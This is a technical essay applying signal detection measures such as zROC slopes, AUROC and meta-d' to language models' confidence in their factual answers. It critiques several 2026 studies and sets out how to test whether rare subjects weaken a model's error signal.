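The human experiments also include a comparison by rarity. In the second experiment of *Word Frequency and Receiver Operating Characteristic Curves in Recognition Memory* (2002), Arndt and Reder had 20 students study 180 nouns and then rate 360. Half were rare, appearing fewer than 4 times per million words of text, and half were common, appearing more than 24 times. The students recognised the rare words better:

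| | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Slope | Intercept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 63% | 20% | 0.64 | 1.01 |
| Common words | 58% | 37% | 0.77 | 0.64 |

By the formulas above, these lines correspond to a *d_a* of about 1.20 for rare words and 0.72 for common ones, or areas of 0.80 and 0.69. Both sensitivity and the shape of the curve therefore changed with rarity. *Empirical generality of data from recognition memory receiver-operating characteristic functions* (Ratcliff, McKoon and Tindall, 1994) also found that the slope changed with word frequency, but that it stayed constant across differences in list length and in how strongly people had learned the words. Yonelinas, however, found that shorter lists lowered the slope.

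Arndt and Reder favour a dual-process explanation. People have met common words in so many settings that even unstudied ones feel familiar, which produces false alarms. A rare word has fewer competing associations, so people can more easily recollect seeing it on the list. In their first experiment, 35 students had to reject words that had changed between singular and plural, such as "frogs" after studying "frog". Familiarity helps little with this task, and the zROC curved as the recollection account predicts. The students recollected an estimated 29% of the rare words and 21% of the common ones.

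These experiments don't show that a language model's error signal should also work better on rare subjects, because they tested memory for a studied list of words, not factual knowledge. Every participant saw each studied word for the same two seconds, so rarity reduced only the earlier exposure that could cause confusion, whereas a language model learns less about a subject when it is rare.

The memory experiments also compared different groups, old words and new words, and a word's rarity could not change which group it belonged to. With a language model, the groups are correct and incorrect answers, and a fact's rarity can affect both whether the answer is correct and how confident the model is in it. The slope for rare facts could be lower than, higher than or the same as the slope for common facts, and only measurements on language models can show which.

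## Two studies that fitted signal detection models to language model confidence

Cacioli, an independent researcher in Melbourne, has published two studies that measure zROC slopes in language models. Both mark answers to trivia questions automatically and use the average log-probability of an answer's tokens as the error signal. The first study appeared in March 2026 and tested three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters: Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Base. The base model was trained only to predict text, and the Instruct models had extra training to follow instructions. Each model answered 8,000 questions from the public sets TriviaQA and Natural Questions at seven temperatures, for a total of 168,000 answers.

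The second study reuses those answers and adds a fourth model, Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, bringing the total to 224,000 answers. Because the answers overlap, any disagreement between the studies about the first three models must come from the marking or the analysis. Cacioli has revised the second study twice, replacing its main measure in the version of 15 July 2026 and correcting its marking in the version of 30 July.

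### Temperature changed more than the criterion

The first study tested whether temperature, which sets how random a model's output is, affects a language model in the same way that a change in rewards affects a listener. If it did, *c* would change and AUROC would stay the same.

Temperature affected both the criterion, *c*, and AUROC. On TriviaQA, raising the temperature from 0.1 to 2.0 made Llama-3-Base's criterion less lenient, moving *c* from −2.51 to −1.43, and raised its AUROC from 0.75 to 0.86. Mistral's AUROC rose from 0.62 to 0.76. Accuracy fell in every condition. Cacioli had also predicted that *d_a* would drop at temperatures above 1, but it was higher at 2.0 than at 1.0 in five of the six combinations of model and question set.

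Because accuracy fell, the models can't have known more at high temperatures. Cacioli's explanation is that temperature also changes the answers, so the comparison with human experiments doesn't hold. Many of the additional errors probably contain unlikely words, which give them low log-probabilities and make them easy to spot.

The second study found a weaker effect. Between temperatures of 0.3 and 1.0, the signal's informativeness changed materially for Llama-3-Base but barely changed for the other three models.

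Part of the rise in the first study may come from its main analysis sorting log-probabilities into bins of equal width. At low temperatures most log-probabilities are close to 0, so a large share of the answers can land in one bin, and the ROC curve then doesn't reflect differences in confidence among them. The second study used eight bins, each holding an eighth of the answers at a temperature of 1.0. For the same Mistral answers at that temperature, the AUROC is 0.713 in the first study and 0.855 in the second. For Llama-3-Base they are nearly identical, at 0.836 and 0.839. The temperature effect is therefore fairly secure for Llama-3-Base but doubtful for Mistral.

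### Instruction tuning and cautious prompts

The first study also compared the two Llama models, one with instruction tuning and one without. On TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0, their *d_a* differed by 0.055 and their *c* by 0.480, with the tuned model more lenient. Cacioli concludes that tuning mainly changes a model's response policy and has little effect on how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

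"Response policy" may be too strong a term, because neither model was choosing whether to answer. If tuning only makes a model's phrasing more predictable, log-probabilities rise for both right and wrong answers, and *c* falls without the model becoming more likely to answer. The comparison also covers only one pair of models.

Cacioli then tried to move the criterion directly by giving the tuned models standing instructions to be bold or cautious. The cautious instructions made Llama-3-Instruct refuse 10.6% of questions and Mistral 8.0%. Among the remaining answers, *c* moved by at most 0.11, while *d_a* fell by 0.11 to 0.25. Cacioli suggests that the instructions disrupted the models' processing rather than cleanly shifting a threshold. The refusals alone could also have lowered *d_a*. If the models mostly refused questions on which their errors would have been easy to detect, the remaining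 errors would be harder to tell from correct answers.

All these results depend on a signal that partly measures fluency, so the models' own errors often score higher than correct answers supplied from outside. Cacioli argues that comparisons between conditions remain valid because this bias is the same in every condition. That assumption seems doubtful when conditions differ in temperature, which changes how fluent the errors are, or in instruction tuning, which changes how a model phrases everything.

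### Meta-d' and why it fails on open questions

The original version of the second study used meta-d', the standard measure in research on human metacognition. It is meant to separate good monitoring from good performance, since AUROC can fall simply because a task is so hard that people guess.

Meta-d' applies to tasks with two options, such as deciding whether a scan is normal or abnormal. A researcher first calculates *d'* for the decisions. Meta-d' is the *d'* that an ideal observer, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind the decision, would need to produce the observed confidence ratings. A radiologist with a *d'* of 2 and a meta-d' of 1.5 has an M-ratio (meta-d' divided by *d'*) of 0.75, which means that the confidence ratings did not use all the evidence behind the decisions.

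Servajean and Servajean measured M-ratio on their two-choice tasks. In one, a model judged whether someone had deleted the word "the" from a sentence. GPT-5's *d'* on that task was more than twice that of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp or Mistral-Medium, but the differences in M-ratio were too small or uncertain to show which model monitored itself best. Across all the models and tasks, the M-ratios were between 0.5 and 1.

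An open question has no pair of options from which to calculate *d'*, so the original version of the second study treated correct and incorrect answers as the two kinds of stimulus, and high and low confidence as the two responses. Both *d'* and meta-d' then came from the same table of correctness by confidence, so their ratio had to be close to 1. At a temperature of 1.0, the four ratios ranged from 0.85 to 1.05. Cacioli later found that the ratios had a rank correlation of 0.95 with the models' zROC slopes, and withdrew the measure.

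The equation of the zROC line shows why the ratio follows the slope. On a line with slope *s* and intercept *a*:

$$z(H) - z(F) = a + (s-1)\,z(F)$$

If the slope is 1, this difference is the same at every threshold. If the slope is 1.3 and the intercept is 1.38, the difference is 1.38 at a false-alarm rate of 50% and 0.89 at a rate of 5%. Both values come from the same signal and no information has been lost, but the ratio of the second to the first, 0.64, could be mistaken for a serious loss.

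*Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), a study of stated confidence, has the same problem. Dai and Wang asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100 after each answer and reported M-ratios from 0.62 for Qwen3-30B to 0.92 for GPT-5.2. A 0–20 scale raised the ratio, such as from 0.82 to 0.89 for Llama-4-Maverick. However, they define both *d'* and meta-d' by the shares of correct answers and errors above a confidence cutoff. The two measures differ only in their cutoffs, so a ratio below 1 could reflect the shape of the ROC curve. The scale may still affect the quality of stated confidence, but M-ratios calculated this way are weak evidence that it does.

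### Measuring confidence as information

In place of the M-ratio, the second study uses an information measure based on work by the neuroscientist Peter Dayan:

$$\text{meta-}I_{2r} = \frac{I(\text{correct};\,\text{confidence})}{H(\text{correct})}$$

The denominator, *H*, is the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct before anyone looks at its confidence. The numerator, *I*, is how much of that uncertainty the confidence removes on average. Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, so the initial uncertainty is one bit, and confidence is high for 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the errors. An answer with high confidence then has an 80% chance of being correct, which leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty, and an answer with low confidence leaves the same amount. Confidence has removed 0.28 bits, so the measure is 0.28. The measure ranges from 0, when confidence gives no information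 about correctness, to 1, when it removes all the uncertainty.

The measure doesn't assume bell curves or require two options. Small samples inflate it, because random data contain some accidental patterns. To correct for this, Cacioli shuffled the confidence values among the answers 2,000 times and subtracted the information that remained.

The new measure doesn't do everything that meta-d' was meant to do. It adjusts for the share of answers that are correct but not for how difficult the errors are to detect. The four models also had such similar accuracies that the adjustment made almost no difference, and the measure ranked them in the same order as AUROC. The version of 15 July gives these results for TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0, before the correction to the marking:

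| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Information | zROC slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.7% | 0.855 | 0.328 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 42.8% | 0.839 | 0.292 | 1.18 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 54.3% | 0.831 | 0.276 | 0.86 |
| Gemma-2-9B-Instruct | 60.0% | 0.747 | 0.143 | 0.99 |

Mistral had the lowest M-ratio of the four models but the highest information score. The table also appears to show that confidence is most informative in the least accurate models. Cacioli warned against reading much into this, partly because there were only four models. A weak model also makes many obvious errors with low confidence, whereas a stronger model's errors are more often near misses, which would be harder to detect even if both models monitored themselves equally well.

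Comparisons between generations of a model raise the same issue. In *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas*, Cacioli (2026) asked 33 models to state their confidence on multiple-choice questions. AUROC rose from 0.57 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.77 for Gemma 4 31B, mainly because the newer model correctly answered 83% of the questions that the older one had got wrong with high confidence. The newer model was hardly less confident on the ones it still got wrong. AUROC also rose from 0.71 for Claude Opus 4.1 to 0.80 for Claude Opus 4.5, but in this case the newer model was about 8 points less confident on the errors that remained.

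### Weak subjects and the gains from abstention

Confidence was more informative in some subjects than in others. In the second study's figures of 15 July, it was most informative in arts and literature for all four models. It was least informative in science and technology for three of them and in geography for Gemma. Gemma had the largest relative difference, scoring 0.194 in arts and literature and 0.065 in geography. Llama-3-Instruct scored half as much in science and technology as in arts and literature. The first study also found the lowest *d_a* in science and technology, with values from 1.07 to 1.43.

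The atlas found a similar weakness with a different signal. Across its 33 models, the mean AUROC of stated confidence was 0.66 for both natural science and formal reasoning, compared with 0.75 for applied and professional subjects such as medicine and law. The applied questions had the lowest accuracy of the six subject groups, so harder subjects don't always have worse confidence signals. The ranking holds only for the models as a group. When Cacioli randomly split the questions in half, the two halves gave quite different subject profiles for the same model.

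The second study also calculated how much accuracy each model would gain by answering only the half of the questions it was most confident about. Mistral's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 70.7%, Llama-3-Base's from 42.8% to 68.1%, and Gemma's from 60.0% to 77.4%.

With a perfect signal, Mistral's accuracy could have reached only 85.4%, because it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. Its real signal achieved about two thirds of the possible gain. Gemma could have reached 100%, and its signal achieved a little over two fifths of the possible gain. Even so, 23% of the answers Gemma showed users would be wrong, compared with 29% for Mistral. An organisation choosing between them should therefore compare error rates after abstention rather than gains.

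### Opposite slopes for the same answers

The first study reported slopes between 0.52 and 0.84, which means that confidence varied more among correct answers than among errors for every model. The second study found slopes on both sides of 1. The first study also fitted two bell curves directly to the data and reported the ratio of their spreads as *s*, which provides a third estimate. For TriviaQA at a temperature of 1.0, with the second study's slopes again taken from the version of 15 July:

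| Model | First study, slope of line | First study, fitted *s* | Second study, slope of line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 0.63 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B-Base | 0.78 | 1.17 | 1.18 |

For Llama-3-Base, the line in the first study suggests that correct answers vary more than errors, while the other two estimates suggest the opposite. The three estimates for Natural Questions conflict in the same way, at 0.84, 1.38 and 1.24.

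It is not entirely clear whether the first study's *s* is the slope or its reciprocal. Its formula for *d_a* suits the reciprocal, but its fitted values match the second study much better if *s* is the slope. If *s* is the reciprocal, the first study's two estimates agree for Llama-3-Base but contradict each other for both tuned models. Either way, the choice of estimator changes which group appears more variable for at least one model.

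Much of the difference between the two lines may come from where the thresholds were placed. The first study's *c* values of around −2 suggest that many of its thresholds were so lenient that nearly every answer passed, whereas the second study's thresholds were spread evenly across the answers. If the zROC bends, a line fitted to its lenient end will have a different slope from a line fitted to the whole curve.

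The second study's lines fitted the points closely, with an *R*² of at least 0.98, but the points could still follow a curve. The curved example in the previous section, where a tenth of the errors had the same confidence as correct answers, has an *R*² of 0.99. Bins may not be the whole explanation either, because Cacioli reports that the first study's results for the Llama models were stable when equal-count bins replaced equal-width ones.

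This weakens Cacioli's suggestion in the first study that instruction tuning exaggerates the difference between facts a model knows well and facts it barely knows. Cacioli based this on the tuned models' slopes, which were between 0.52 and 0.63 at most settings, well below the 0.80 typical of human recognition memory. In the second study, the same two models have slopes of 0.81 and 0.86 on TriviaQA, close to the human value. The tuned models still have lower slopes than Llama-3-Base in both studies, so tuning may have a smaller effect than the first study suggested.

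A report of a slope measured at only a few thresholds should list the thresholds and plot the points. A claim about which group varies more is much more reliable if it also holds with a second binning method and a second estimator.

### What marking errors do to a slope

The correction of 30 July concerned a more basic problem with how the answers were marked. The marking program accepted an answer only if its text exactly or closely matched an entry in a list of correct answers, so it could reject a correct name inside a long sentence. Cacioli found that the program had missed 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's.

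Correcting the marking removed the main result, that less accurate models had more informative confidence. It also raised some slopes and lowered others. The corrected slopes range from 0.78 to 1.18, so the models still differ in the direction of their asymmetry. The accuracies, information scores and abstention gains in the earlier version are less reliable, because they all depend on which answers count as correct.

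The first study's marking missed about 30% of correct answers. An earlier check had been falsely reassuring, because making the required text match stricter or looser changed AUROC by at most 0.007. Varying the match can't reveal the mistake when a long correct answer fails at every setting, so someone has to read a sample of the answers.

Correct answers marked as errors can distort the slope even if the mismarking is unrelated to confidence. Suppose a model gives 500 correct answers and 500 errors. Confidence has a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and the means are 1.5 apart, so the true slope is 1 and the AUROC is 0.86. If 200 correct answers are randomly marked as errors, the error group contains 500 real errors and 200 correct answers with generally higher confidence. The group's standard deviation is then 1.21, so errors appear more variable than correct answers, and the AUROC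 drops to 0.75.

The distortion can also go the other way. Suppose the 200 missed answers are long-winded and have log-probabilities close to the average for errors, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The other 300 correct answers average 1, with a standard deviation of 1. Correct marking would give a ratio of spreads of 1.07. When the 200 answers are counted as errors, the errors look less variable than they are, and the ratio falls to 0.86.

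Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) prove in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* that marking errors unrelated to the confidence signal add noise and can pull AUROC towards 0.5, but do not systematically favour one signal over another. Errors related to the signal can make it look either better or worse than it is. Answer length often creates such a relationship, because many text-matching methods penalise long answers and many confidence signals also depend on length. Averaging log-probabilities over tokens reduces the direct effect of length, but long and short answers can still differ in how predictable their words are.

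Marking errors reduce the measured AUROC of good confidence signals the most. In *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, Ilia and Aziz (2026) compared automatic marking with human marking for seven signals. For Llama-3.1-8B on TriviaQA, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.92 when people marked the answers. It fell by an average of 0.11 with the better automatic markers and 0.22 with middling ones. The worst signal had an AUROC of 0.69 with human marking, and it fell by only 0.07 and 0.05. Poor marking can therefore hide a real difference between signals. Ilia and Aziz also surveyed 67 papers on confidence in generated text and found that 61 used automatic marking, but only 14 of those checked it against human judgement.

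Marking by another language model can be accurate enough to avoid this. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) checked a language model's marking of 500 answers by reading the 214 that didn't exactly match an accepted answer. It changed two of the marks, which raised its probe's AUROC from 0.9621 to 0.9624.

However, a low overall error rate is not always enough. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) argues that researchers should test whether the difference they report still holds once the marker's mistakes are accounted for. If a marker misses 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, its average error rate gives little idea of how much it has distorted the comparison.

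The confidence values need checking as well as the answers. In the first version of the atlas, the program that extracted stated confidence inserted 50 whenever it could not find a number. This happened for 980 of the 1,500 answers from GPT-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI. With those values included, the model had an AUROC of 0.53 and appeared almost unable to detect its errors. On the answers for which it had stated a confidence, its AUROC was 0.80.

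### Small models and one author

Both signal detection studies tested models far smaller than the leading systems of 2026. Cacioli also used quantised models, which store each parameter with fewer bits, so that each model would fit on a single graphics card. Cacioli argues that quantisation preserves the relationship between confidence and accuracy, because accuracy still increased from the least confident quarter of answers to the most confident. This shows that the quantised models had a useful signal, but not that the full-precision models would have the same slopes.

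The atlas includes much larger models, but it can't fill this gap because it measures stated confidence on multiple-choice questions and reports AUROC, not zROC slopes. Results from one way of measuring confidence also may not apply to another. For the 20 models that Cacioli had also tested by asking them to keep or withdraw each answer, AUROC on that test did not correlate with AUROC for stated confidence.

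The three papers also share one author, and the two signal detection studies use mostly the same answers and the same marking method. Their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent teams would be. The code and data are public, so other researchers could re-mark the answers and recalculate the slopes without running the models again. They could also sort the questions by how rare their subjects are, which neither study did.

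## How to test whether rarity weakens the error signal

A researcher can test how rarity affects self-monitoring by sorting questions into rarity bands, which are groups of questions about similarly rare subjects. One model answers every question, and the researcher records the same error signal for each answer, grades the answers, and fits a separate ROC curve for each band. The researcher then calculates each band's base rate, *d_a*, zROC slope, and hit and false-alarm rates at a fixed confidence threshold. That threshold has to be the same raw number in every band, because the criterion *c* can change even when the threshold does not.

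The model also has to answer every question, including those it would normally decline. Otherwise the refusals drop out of the analysis, and rare bands probably contain more of them. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with a second prompt. The model may first reply "I don't know", but the researchers then ask for its best guess, which shows whether it would have answered correctly.

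### What each kind of failure would look like

The table returns to the model that gets 80% of common questions and 20% of rare ones right. It shows what the same threshold would do on rare questions if only accuracy fell, and if one other thing changed as well:

| Band | d_a | Slope | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Errors among answers shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 1.68 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 6% |
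| Rare, only accuracy lower | 1.68 | 1 | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Rare, signal also weaker | 0.51 | 1 | 60% | 40% | 73% |
| Rare, confidence also higher on all answers | 1.68 | 1 | 91% | 37% | 62% |
| Rare, confidence also more variable among errors | 1.32 | 1.5 | 80% | 29% | 59% |

The ROC curve for rare cases differs from the one for common cases only if the signal is weaker or confidence varies more among errors. If the only difference is that confidence is higher on every answer, here by half a standard deviation, raising the threshold by the same amount brings the share of errors back to 50%.

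A change in slope matters most to a cautious user, who might raise the confidence threshold until only half of the correct answers pass. At that threshold, 27% of the answers that pass are wrong if only accuracy has fallen, but 51% are wrong if confidence also varies more among errors, because many errors then have very high confidence.

A lower *d_a* in the rare band would show that the signal is less useful there, but not why, because lucky guesses alone could lower it substantially. Suppose a model's error signal identifies guesses perfectly, and 2% of the guesses are right. In a band where the model gets 52% of questions right, hardly any of the correct answers are guesses, and the signal's AUROC is 0.99. In a band where it gets 5% right, nearly two fifths of the correct answers are guesses that the signal can't distinguish from errors, and the AUROC is 0.81. Questions with many possible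 answers reduce this problem, because fewer guesses succeed.

### The nearest existing studies

Searches of preprints in December 2026 found no study that reports *d_a*, criterion and zROC slope separately for each rarity band, though several have done part of this analysis.

In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) grouped 2,000 patient records by how common each patient's disease is, and measured accuracy and AUROC. Their results show why the base rate needs reporting alongside the signal. Eight small models put the right diagnosis first in at most 4.6% of the ultra-rare cases. If such a model answers only a tenth of those cases, even a perfect signal can't make more than 46% of its answers correct.

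*SpanUQ* (2026) compares AUROC across three groups of biographies, sorted by their subjects' page views. Its test set balances certain and uncertain passages, which removes most of the natural difference in uncertainty between famous and obscure people. Zong and colleagues compared common with rare questions, but their models either answered or abstained. This binary choice gives one ROC point per band, which is too few to estimate a slope.

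Banding has also been used outside factual knowledge. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) gave Gemma 3 12B visual tasks, such as judging a difference in size, and sorted the trials into four bins by stimulus strength. Confidence still predicted correctness after this adjustment, so it did not merely reflect how easy each trial was. Unlike the size of a shape, which an experimenter can set exactly, the rarity of a fact has to be estimated.

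### Choosing a measure of rarity

Wikipedia page views are the easiest measure of rarity to get. *When Not to Trust Language Models* used them partly because developers of models such as GPT-3 had not released their training text. Looking up page views requires only the subject of the question, so a deployed system could do it before answering.

Page views measure public interest, though, not how often a model has read about a subject. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, could compare the two directly because the OLMo models' training corpus is public. They counted mentions of people, places, organisations, artworks and products in its 7.4 trillion tokens, and kept the 200 most mentioned and 200 least mentioned of each type. Page views and mentions had an average rank correlation of 0.76 across all 2,000 subjects,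 but only 0.10 among the least mentioned subjects, and about zero among the least mentioned people and places.

The contrast is partly a product of the sampling, because leaving out the middle of the range raises the overall correlation and looking only at the rarest subjects lowers the correlation among them. But it suggests that page views can separate common subjects from rare ones, and that dividing the rare subjects further by page views would produce groups that hardly differ in how much the training data covers them.

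Other comparisons give very different figures. *The Rise of Parameter Specialization for Knowledge Storage in Large Language Models* (2025) found a rank correlation of 0.81 between popularity and mentions in the Pile, a large public training corpus, for 525 concepts. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) found only 0.35 between page views and mentions in 200,000 Wikipedia articles. Counting database entries is no more reliable. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) found a rank correlation of just 0.26 between how often a subject appears in the public database Wikidata and how often it appears in Dolma, the OLMo training corpus.

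Page views also change over time. Mozafari and colleagues stopped counting them at the end of 2024, when the OLMo corpus ends, because later news can make a subject such as Greenland much more popular than it was in the training text.

Counting mentions in the corpus avoids these problems but introduces others. A search for "Buffalo Bills" misses sentences that call the football team "Buffalo" or "the team", while a search for "Buffalo" also finds the city. In *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) linked each mention in Wikipedia to a specific subject. More than 97% of the passages they retrieved this way were about the right subject, compared with as few as 27% for searches by name. Counting by name could therefore put an obscure person with a common name in the common band.

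Even an accurate count of how often a subject appears may not measure how rare a fact about it is. A politician may appear in thousands of documents, only one of which gives a birthplace. A closer measure is how often the subject appears with the correct answer, or with the relation in question. *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?* (2024) found that accuracy rose steadily with the subject-relation count, but not with page views.

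Joint counts are less useful when they are very small. Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Popular but Wrong*, counted Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the answer. The median was three articles for basketball players whose birthplace ChatGPT got right and one for those it got wrong. A miscount of one or two articles could therefore move a player into a different band.

The joint count also has to use the correct answer, not the one the model gave. For films and songs, Ni and colleagues found that the number of articles linking the subject to the model's own answer was by itself a good predictor of whether that answer was right. Bands based on this number would already separate correct answers from errors, leaving less for the error signal to distinguish within each band.

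Rarity bands should contain the same mix of question types. If the common band mostly asks about capitals and the rare band about film directors, a difference between their ROC curves may have nothing to do with rarity. The most convincing design would use page views to form two or three broad, matched bands, then repeat the analysis on a model with a public training corpus, using joint counts instead of page views.

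### How pooling the bands can mislead

A single ROC curve fitted to all the questions can look good even if the signal is useless within every band. Suppose a model answers 1,000 common questions with 80% accuracy and 1,000 rare ones with 20% accuracy. It has high confidence on every common question and low confidence on every rare one:

| | Correct answers | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence (common questions) | 800 | 200 |
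| Low confidence (rare questions) | 200 | 800 |

Within each band, all answers have the same confidence, so the AUROC is 0.5. In the pooled data, a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random error with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. They tie with probability 0.32, and ties count half, so the pooled AUROC is 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.80.

A threshold between the two confidence levels passes 80% of the correct answers and 20% of the errors, the same rates as the useful signal in the earlier table. But it does so only by refusing every rare question, including the 200 that the model would get right, so the signal is useless to an organisation whose users ask only about rare subjects.

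Pooling can also make a good signal look weak. Suppose the AUROC is 0.88 within each band, but confidence is one standard deviation higher on rare questions. With the same accuracies as before, the pooled AUROC is only 0.76, because many errors on rare questions have higher confidence than correct answers on common ones.

Pooling questions of different rarity also affects the slope. Suppose a common band has 90% accuracy and an equally large rare band has 50%. Within each band, confidence has a standard deviation of 1 and is unrelated to correctness, but it averages 2 points higher in the common band. Pooling the bands makes the standard deviation among errors 0.90 times that among correct answers, although the two are equal within each band. Cacioli's slopes come from questions of mixed rarity, so they may partly reflect this mixing.

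*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) measures the problem in agents that attempt several tasks. It replaces the confidence at each step with the average for that task and recalculates the AUROC, which then depends only on differences between tasks. The same method works for rarity. In the example above, replacing each answer's confidence with the average for its band leaves the AUROC at 0.80, so all of the apparent skill comes from telling common questions from rare ones.

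Real models show large differences between groups of questions. In Cacioli's atlas of stated confidence, Gemini 2.5 Pro has an overall AUROC of 0.712, which looks moderately useful. But its AUROC is 0.889 (95% interval 0.794 to 0.960) on applied and professional questions and 0.485 (0.470 to 0.497), about chance, on natural science. This was the widest spread among 33 models, and it came from an incomplete run of 981 questions. Profiles of individual models in the atlas are also generally unreliable, so this is better evidence that an average can hide large differences than that Gemini has a lasting weakness in natural science.

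The finest possible bands contain one question each. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, had five reasoning models answer the same mathematics and science questions many times. All four measures of certainty they tested, each based on token probabilities, were better at identifying questions that a model usually gets right than at identifying correct answers to a given question. This held for every model when the researchers averaged certainty over the whole response. For GPT-OSS-20B, certainty was close to useless for comparing answers to the same question.

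A signal that only identifies hard questions can still help a system decide when to abstain. But if a model's certainty mainly reflects how hard a question looks, it may do little to predict errors among questions of similar rarity.

### Comparing the signal with the question alone

Sorting by rarity doesn't remove every difference in difficulty. A further check is to train a simple classifier on the question alone, then measure how much its predictions improve when the model's error signal is added as an input.

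Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, compared probes that read a model's hidden state just before it answered with four classifiers based on features such as the words, length and subject area of the question. For Qwen3-1.7B on 784 questions, the probe predicted correctness only 2.4 percentage points more accurately than the best classifier. On the 153 questions about obscure facts that predate the model's training cutoff, it was 2.5 points less accurate. Both differences are small enough to be noise. The gap was much larger for Llama 3.2 3B, where the probe outperformed the classifiers by 21 to 25 points on samples from PopQA and TriviaQA with equal numbers of right and wrong answers.

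The classifiers also do well on reasoning problems. Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, trained probes to predict whether two models had solved hard mathematics problems. The probes had an AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 and 0.78 for a classifier that used features of the written reasoning, such as how often the model backtracked. This advantage was smaller than the 0.05 the team had decided in advance to require as evidence that the probes used information in the hidden states.

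A signal that adds little when answers to different questions are compared can still carry information that the question doesn't. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) probed a 2.6-billion-parameter model early in its reasoning on logic puzzles. On a set of 1,164 puzzles, the probe's AUROC was 0.683, and a baseline that used token probabilities and facts about the puzzle, such as the length of the proof, scored 0.681. Kirin then compared 73 pairs of right and wrong answers, each pair from the same puzzle. The probe scored the right answer higher in 74% of the pairs, and the baseline did so in 52%. A text classifier that read the same opening words did about as well as the probe, so the extra information was also available in the text.

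For the banded test, the question-only classifier should also include the rarity measure. Counts from the training corpus are weak predictors on their own. *Measuring the Impact of Lexical Training Data Coverage on Hallucination Detection* (Zhang, Gotti and colleagues, 2025) reports an AUROC of about 0.6 for how often phrases from a question appeared in the model's training text. An error signal that scored no better than this within a rare band would add little to those counts.

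### How many questions a rare band needs

The precision of a hit rate depends on the number of correct answers, and rare bands have few. Cheang and colleagues found that LLaMA-3-8B gave correct answers to about 52% of questions in their most popular group and 5% in their least popular. At 5% accuracy, 1,000 questions yield 50 correct answers and 950 errors. The standard error of a hit rate near one half is then

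$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

so a measured hit rate of 50% is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 36% to 64%. A false-alarm rate near one half would have a standard error of only 0.016, because it rests on 950 errors. Reducing the standard error of the hit rate to 0.03 would take about 5,600 questions.

The area under the curve is a little easier to estimate. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives a standard error of about 0.04 for an AUROC of 0.80 in this band, so a drop from 0.80 on common facts to 0.75 on rare ones would be indistinguishable from sampling noise.

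The slope is harder to estimate. Even if confidence were exactly normally distributed and the researcher could calculate both standard deviations directly, an estimated slope of 1 would have a standard error of about 0.10. Its 95% interval would run from roughly 0.8 to 1.2, which covers nearly all the slopes Cacioli reported after correcting the marking. Halving the uncertainty takes four times as many questions. Asking each question several times is a poor substitute for adding questions, because answers to the same question tend to be right or wrong together. Kirin accounts for this correlation by resampling whole questions rather than single answers when calculating intervals.

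Existing data would be enough for a coarse test. PopQA has 4,000 questions about its least popular subjects, so a model that gets 15% of them right provides 600 correct answers. The standard error would be 0.02 for a hit rate near one half and could be as low as 0.03 for the slope.

Stronger models have the opposite problem in the common band, where they make too few errors. Half of the model and subject combinations in Cacioli's atlas have 20 errors or fewer, and one estimate is based on only three. Comparing bands requires enough correct answers and enough errors in each, so a model of middling accuracy may work best.

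### Marking answers about obscure subjects

PopQA lists synonyms for each correct answer, which lowers the risk of marking a correct answer wrong, as *Factual Confidence of LLMs* (2024) notes. These lists are probably less complete for obscure subjects. For example, an obscure person is more likely to have been born in a village than in a capital, and editors have had less reason to record the village's older names and alternative spellings.

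If the answer list misses 20 of the 50 correct answers in the rare band, measured accuracy would fall from 5% to 3%. The remaining 30 may be atypical, because they would tend to use the standard form of the name. That form probably has a higher token probability, so the signal could look better than it is. If the missed answers are confident ones, the main effect would be at strict thresholds. Suppose the signal has a *d'* of 1.68 and the missed answers have the same spread of confidence as other correct answers. At a threshold that passes 16% of correct answers, counting the missed ones as errors would raise the false-alarm rate from 0.37% to 0.69%. The increase would look like a small group of confident errors, but it would come from the missed correct answers.

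Missing aliases can also make the signal appear to work better on rare facts than on common ones, even when the list of aliases is much worse for the rare facts. Suppose each band has 1,000 questions and a true AUROC of 0.88, and the program marks 40% of correct answers wrong in the rare band but only 5% in a common band with 80% accuracy. In the rare band, 20 correct answers are mixed in with 950 real errors, and the AUROC hardly changes, at 0.87. In the common band, 40 correct answers are mixed in with only 200 real errors, and the AUROC drops to 0.82.

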